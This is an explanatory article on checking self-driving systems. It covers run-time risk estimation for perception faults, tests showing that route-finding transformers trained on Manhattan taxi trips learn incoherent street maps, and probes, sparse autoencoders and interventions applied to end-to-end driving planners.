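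*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate this risk while the car drives. When a monitor finds a fault, the software builds an alternative version of the scene. For example, if the radar reports an obstacle that the camera missed, the alternative scene includes it. The software then predicts many possible futures for both scenes, assuming that the car keeps to its plan, and gives each future a risk value.

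The relative scenario risk is the probability that the alternative scene exceeds a risk limit when the perceived scene does not:

R = Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

A is the risk in the perceived scene, and B is the risk in the alternative scene. The limit θ adapts to the situation. In the strictest setting for raising an alarm, 99% of the futures predicted for the perceived scene fall below θ.

Suppose the perceived scene omits a pedestrian in the lane, and only 5% of the alternative futures stay below the limit. Even if all of those coincide with safe futures in the perceived scene, R is at least 1 − 0.05 / 0.99, or about 95%. The software raises an alarm if this lowest possible value, after an allowance for sampling error, is above 90%. If the missing object is a parked car in a side street, perhaps 98% of the alternative futures stay below the limit. The lowest possible value is then about 1%, and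 the software raises no alarm.

The researchers designed 100 scenarios in the driving simulator NuPlan and inserted faults such as missing vehicles, phantom obstacles, wrong speeds and misread traffic lights. The car crashed in 24 of them. The table compares their method with one that calculates the probability of a collision in the alternative scene and one that assumes all road users steer towards a collision. The counts for the other two methods follow from their published accuracy and recall.

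| Method | Crashes with an alarm (of 24) | False alarms (of 76) | Average warning (seconds) | Average running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative scenario risk | 22 | 5 | 4.7 | 0.29 |
| Collision probability | 22 | 57 | 4.3 | 0.25 |
| Worst-case behaviour | 23 | 71 | 7.1 | 0.01 |

The worst-case method gave the earliest warnings and missed only one crash, but it raised an alarm in almost every harmless scenario. When the risk-rating method was made more sensitive, with a limit that covered only 90% of the perceived futures, it caught 23 crashes instead of 22, but its false alarms rose from 5 to 19. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the car does after an alarm. Avoiding one more crash may justify slowing down gently 14 more times, but it may not justify 14 more emergency stops on a motorway.

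These results cover only the risk estimate. The researchers built the alternative scenes from the simulator's true data with a little noise added, as if a monitor had already found the fault and worked out what was really there. In a real car, the risk estimate can only be as good as the monitor that supplies the alternative scene. If the earlier monitor's recall of 67% applied and the two stages failed independently, together they would catch about 61% of dangerous faults.

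When only the radar detects a pedestrian and the monitor attributes the disagreement to a radar fault, the alternative scene also leaves the pedestrian out, so the calculated risk stays low. The method requires the real scene to be among the alternatives it considers. A more cautious monitor could therefore include a scene in which the radar is right, even when the camera and lidar both show an empty road, and use the possible harm to decide whether the car should slow down.

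## A route-finding network with a false map of Manhattan

Some driving systems are a single neural network that turns camera images into steering or a planned path. A monitor that compares object lists can't check these systems, since they don't produce object lists and their representation of the street is spread over many internal values. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in a simpler setting, where the correct world model is a street map.

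### Directions learned from taxi trips

The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and wrote routes between them as compass directions, such as "east, north, north". They trained transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, to predict the next direction. The networks received the start, the destination and the directions so far, but not a map. The real map had 4,580 junctions and 9,846 stretches of street.

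The researchers trained networks on 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and 91 million random walks through the streets.

By the usual measures, all three networks did very well. For trips not in the training data, 96% to 99% of their routes were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. The turn to which they assigned the highest probability was legal in nearly 100% of cases.

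But a legal next turn can be very weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

### Two tests on four junctions

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. Suppose four two-way streets form a square, with junction A at the north-west corner, B at the north-east, C at the south-west and D at the south-east.

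The routes "east, south" and "south, east" both lead from A to D. The legal continuations from D, such as "west, north", are the same whichever route the driver took. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both routes. If it allows "west, north" after only one route, it fails the test for this pair.

Suppose roadworks close the street between A and B. The only legal turn from either junction is then south, so checking the next turn cannot show whether the network distinguishes A from B. The difference appears one turn later, because "south, east" is legal from A but leads off the map from B. The distinction test counts only minimal sequences of this kind, which are legal from both junctions until the last turn. Up to a length of four turns, two minimal sequences are legal from A but not from B: "south, east" and "south, north, south, east".

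If the network separates A from B by "south, east" but allows the longer sequence from both, it finds one of the two real distinctions, so its recall is 50%. If it also allows "south, north, east" from A but not from B, that distinction is false, because the closed street makes the sequence illegal from both. One of the network's two distinctions is then correct, so its precision is also 50%.

In the Manhattan experiment, two routes counted as equivalent only if they had reached the same junction and were headed for the same destination. A continuation counted as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%.

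| Training routes | Legal next turn | Junction found by a probe | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The probe is a small separate model that predicts the current junction from a network's internal values. It was usually right, even though the networks often treated two routes to the same junction differently.

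The compression test is strict because the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted a single mismatch as a failure. A score of 10% therefore means that 90% of the pairs had at least one mismatch, not that 90% of the continuations were wrong. The low recall may partly reflect the training, since a network trained only on shortest routes would tend to give a legal but roundabout turn a probability below 1%. That doesn't explain the compression failures, because the network should assign the same probabilities to the next turns after two routes that reach the same junction with the same destination.

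Transformers sometimes do well on these tests. In the board game Othello, a network trained on artificially generated games scored 98% on compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0%. The two had performed about equally well on older tests.

### Streets that do not exist

To make the errors visible, the researchers drew the map that the networks' routes implied. They collected 6,400 routes between randomly chosen junctions and used software to connect Manhattan's real junctions to match those routes. The software used real streets wherever it could and invented a street only when a network's directions would otherwise have been impossible.

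The resulting map for the network trained on random routes contained flyovers across other streets and streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled north-west that headed east. About 20% of the routes used to draw it were invalid. To check whether occasional errors could produce such a map, the researchers randomly corrupted the same share of a set of correct routes. The map drawn from that set was much closer to the real one.

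Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map because the network doesn't contain a drawing of Manhattan. Another reconstruction method would produce different nonexistent streets, but the map was incoherent with every setting they tried.

### When the driver has to turn off

They then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

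| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest training routes had about 38 turns on average. At a detour rate of 1% per turn, about 32% of routes that long would contain at least one detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points at that rate, so if the test routes were about as long, a single detour usually made that network fail.

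The network trained on random routes handled replaced turns far better, although its map was also false. It still completed 97% of trips when the researchers replaced half its turns. Its success rate fell to 51% only when they replaced three-quarters, each time with the legal turn it had rated least likely.

The network with the best test scores also handled detours best, but this doesn't prove that the false maps caused the failures. The training data for a network trained only on shortest routes contains no examples of drivers recovering from wrong turns, which could explain both its poor scores and its trouble with detours.

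### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

A follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examined how a trained network learns a new task. When a few examples fit many possible rules, a learning system's tendency towards some rules over others is called its inductive bias. If a network has learned the true world model, it should tend towards rules that depend on the true state. After learning from a few examples, it should give the same answer for two inputs in the same state and usually different answers for inputs in different states.

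The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Software searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law, so the task was possible.

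The network's knowledge of orbits didn't carry over to forces, but this doesn't show that it needed forces for its original task. As the researchers note, Kepler predicted orbits with great precision from geometric patterns before Newton explained them.

### Driving networks without an object list

PilotNet, Nvidia's network for steering cars, has no intermediate results for people to read. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), PilotNet's developers avoided dividing the task into modules because hand-designed interfaces can fail to pass on information that later steps need.

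The drawback, as Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way*, is that the interfaces that made module-level testing possible disappear. A drone above the crossing can still record where the pedestrian was, but the car produces no estimate of the pedestrian's position to compare with the recording.

The taxi experiment suggests a way to test such a network from outside. In a simulator, testers could create the same traffic situation through two different histories and check whether the network plans the same path. They could also compare the network's plans for an empty crossing and for one where a pedestrian is approaching, but is far enough away that the correct steering is the same at first and differs only two seconds later.

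The tests by Vafa and colleagues would be harder to apply to a driving network than to the Manhattan route-finder, because they assume a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and traffic has neither. Different histories can also justify different plans. For example, a cautious network should keep more distance behind a car that has been swerving than behind a steadily driven car in the same position.

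The other approach is to examine the network's internal values, which researchers do in four main ways.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) presents Nvidia's method for producing these maps from PilotNet. The method was fast enough to run on the test car's computer. A common general method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) also describes visual attention, a mechanism in some networks that weights parts of the input. These weights can be displayed in the same way.

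The main objection to saliency maps is that they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. If the map highlights a pedestrian at the kerb, the network may be preparing to brake for her, or it may be using the outline of her coat as the edge of the road. Motzkus and Bernhard add that such maps display lighting and weather poorly because neither has a specific location in the image. In one network they studied, the structure of the image-processing layers produced high values in the middle of the picture, which may have hidden the real signal.

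Saliency maps can still provide useful leads. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) visualised their planner's attention and found that it peaked in distant areas that were often hidden or irrelevant. They suspected that the planner had memorised landmarks from its training drives, and changed its design accordingly.

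### Probes

To build a probe for a driving network, researchers run the network on scenes with known object positions and save its internal values. They train a simple model, the probe, to predict the positions from those values, then test it on other scenes. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the values for each possible answer and chooses the answer with the highest sum.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to test whether driving networks anticipate the movements of other cars. The networks received the positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images, so the study covers prediction and planning but not object recognition. The researchers divided a 100-metre square around the car into 64 cells, and the probe predicted which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They trained a second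 probe on the network's raw input to separate what the network had worked out from what was already easy to read from the input.

In simulated collisions, the probe's signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second before impact. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 14 metres in that second, about the distance it needs to stop if it brakes immediately at 7 metres per second squared. The cells were 12.5 metres wide, more than three traffic lanes, so the probe could not show whether the network predicted that a vehicle would enter the car's own lane.

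A probe may also find information that the network never uses. In the taxi experiment, the probe found the correct junction in 91% of cases for a network that passed the compression test in only 10%. Vafa and colleagues explain that if several descriptions of the state can be read from the same internal values, a probe cannot show which one the network uses. A probe can also miss information that the network has, if the researcher looks for it in the wrong form. In Othello, probes that labelled discs as black or white gave different results from probes that labelled them as the current player's or the opponent's.

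A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal values as a combination of a few features from a larger set. Researchers don't have to choose a question in advance; they work out what each feature stands for from the scenes that activate it most. Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to two end-to-end planners. They found that some features responded to cars ahead and others to lane markings, and that a strongly active feature did not necessarily contribute to the chosen path.

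Removing the rear camera's images from one planner changed none of its features. The planner had apparently learned to ignore that camera, so its picture of the surroundings had a gap behind the car even though the hardware was working.

The features are specific to one network. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot models that combine vision, language and action, notes that each model has its own set. A tester would probably have to identify the features again after retraining. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against expecting clean features, because a robot can complete its tasks without understanding those tasks in a general way.

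### Auxiliary outputs

Developers can also train the network to produce an object list alongside its plan. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes such a design from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division that operated the car in Tempe. The network detects objects, predicts their movements and plans a path, and training minimises the combined error:

L = L_perception + β L_planning

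The factor β sets how much planning errors count relative to perception errors. Testers can compare the resulting list with a reference in the usual way. Learning to detect objects may also help the network learn to drive.

However, the list may have no direct influence on the steering. In the design that Holtz and colleagues built on, the detection and planning parts read the same internal representation, but the planner does not use the detections. Engineers could remove the detection part after training and the car would drive exactly as before. If a pedestrian appears on the display, the shared representation contains enough information to find her, but the planner may not be using that information.

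Other designs pass the list of detections to the planner, which makes the list better evidence. Testers can tell the two designs apart by deleting a pedestrian from the list, as with the truck in the drone example.

### Interventions

In an intervention, researchers change something inside the network and measure the effect on its behaviour. This is the most direct way to find out whether the network uses a piece of information.

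Jeon and colleagues used their probes to alter the network's internal values. The probe's weights for each cell define a direction in those values. Adding this direction to the values for a particular vehicle makes the probe predict that the vehicle will move to that cell. The researchers sometimes moved the predicted position into the car's path and sometimes corrected a wrong prediction.

The predictions affected the car's plan in roughly six cases out of ten. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a network that imitated recorded drivers, 37 of 58 for one that had learned by trial and error in simulation, and 40 of 64 for a more advanced imitation model. But the researchers read the plan with another probe and did not let the car drive on, so the result has the same weaknesses as other probe results. The artificial values may also differ from any that a real scene would produce.

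*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* avoids the second probe.

In this 2026 study of small models that describe traffic scenes in words, researchers shifted a model's internal values along a probe's direction and recorded its answer. The description could change as expected, which is evidence that the model can use that direction, at least when researchers shift the values along it.

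Removing an object altogether needs no probe. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did this with SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that keeps a separate internal entry for each detected object. They removed one entry at a time and measured how far the plan moved. They also calculated from the object's position, speed and type how plausible it was that the object could affect the car. Leaving out a term for variation between environments, their score is:

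suspicion = influence × (1 − plausibility)

A roadside object with an influence of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.05 scores 0.86, which suggests that the planner is reacting to something irrelevant. A car directly ahead with an influence of 1 and a plausibility of 0.9 scores only 0.1. The method sets the score to zero for any object whose plausibility reaches a fixed upper limit, so it never flags an object that clearly could affect the car.

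On nuScenes recordings, objects that could physically affect the car influenced its plan 9.5 times as much as those that could not. In some frames, though, an irrelevant object changed the plan as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the usual open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

The audit relies on the planner's own detections, so if SparseDrive misses a pedestrian, there is no entry to remove. The plausibility rule can also be wrong, because a football on the pavement can't damage a car but is a good reason to slow down.

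Motzkus and Bernhard used interventions to change how a planner drives. They found that a feature for a car ahead also affected the planner's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at lights. They then switched off three other features that seemed harmful, and the planner's overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The original planner, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.75 to 0.88, but the score for progress fell from 0.64 to 0.54, so part of the improvement came from driving more cautiously.

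### How much of a map a driver needs

These methods all look for things a person would recognise, such as a junction, a pedestrian or a car ahead. A network might drive well with a representation that contains none of these in recognisable form, just as a person who gives good directions may have a poor mental map. PilotNet's developers made a similar argument against hand-designed interfaces.

There is evidence that an imperfect model can be good enough for a task. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to predict the whole board, the networks often got discs wrong, but the predicted board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the task. Jeon and colleagues also found cases where the plan stayed roughly correct although the prediction for another vehicle was imperfect.

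Holtz and colleagues improved driving by making the planner's input coarser. They reduced it from a grid of 100 by 100 cells to one of 25 by 15, partly by leaving out the areas furthest to the left and right. In closed-loop simulation, the share of routes completed successfully rose from 36% to 57%, but it fell to 41% when they reduced the grid further, to 20 by 12. Other researchers had found that finer grids help with detecting objects, so a representation that is better for detection can be worse for planning.

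Deciding what the task includes is hard. Both networks had false maps, but the one trained on random routes could still handle most detours, while the one trained on shortest routes did well only as long as no streets were closed. Even a tester who accepts that a network's internal picture need not look like a map still has to change the conditions in the ways that real use will change them, which for a city taxi includes daily roadworks.
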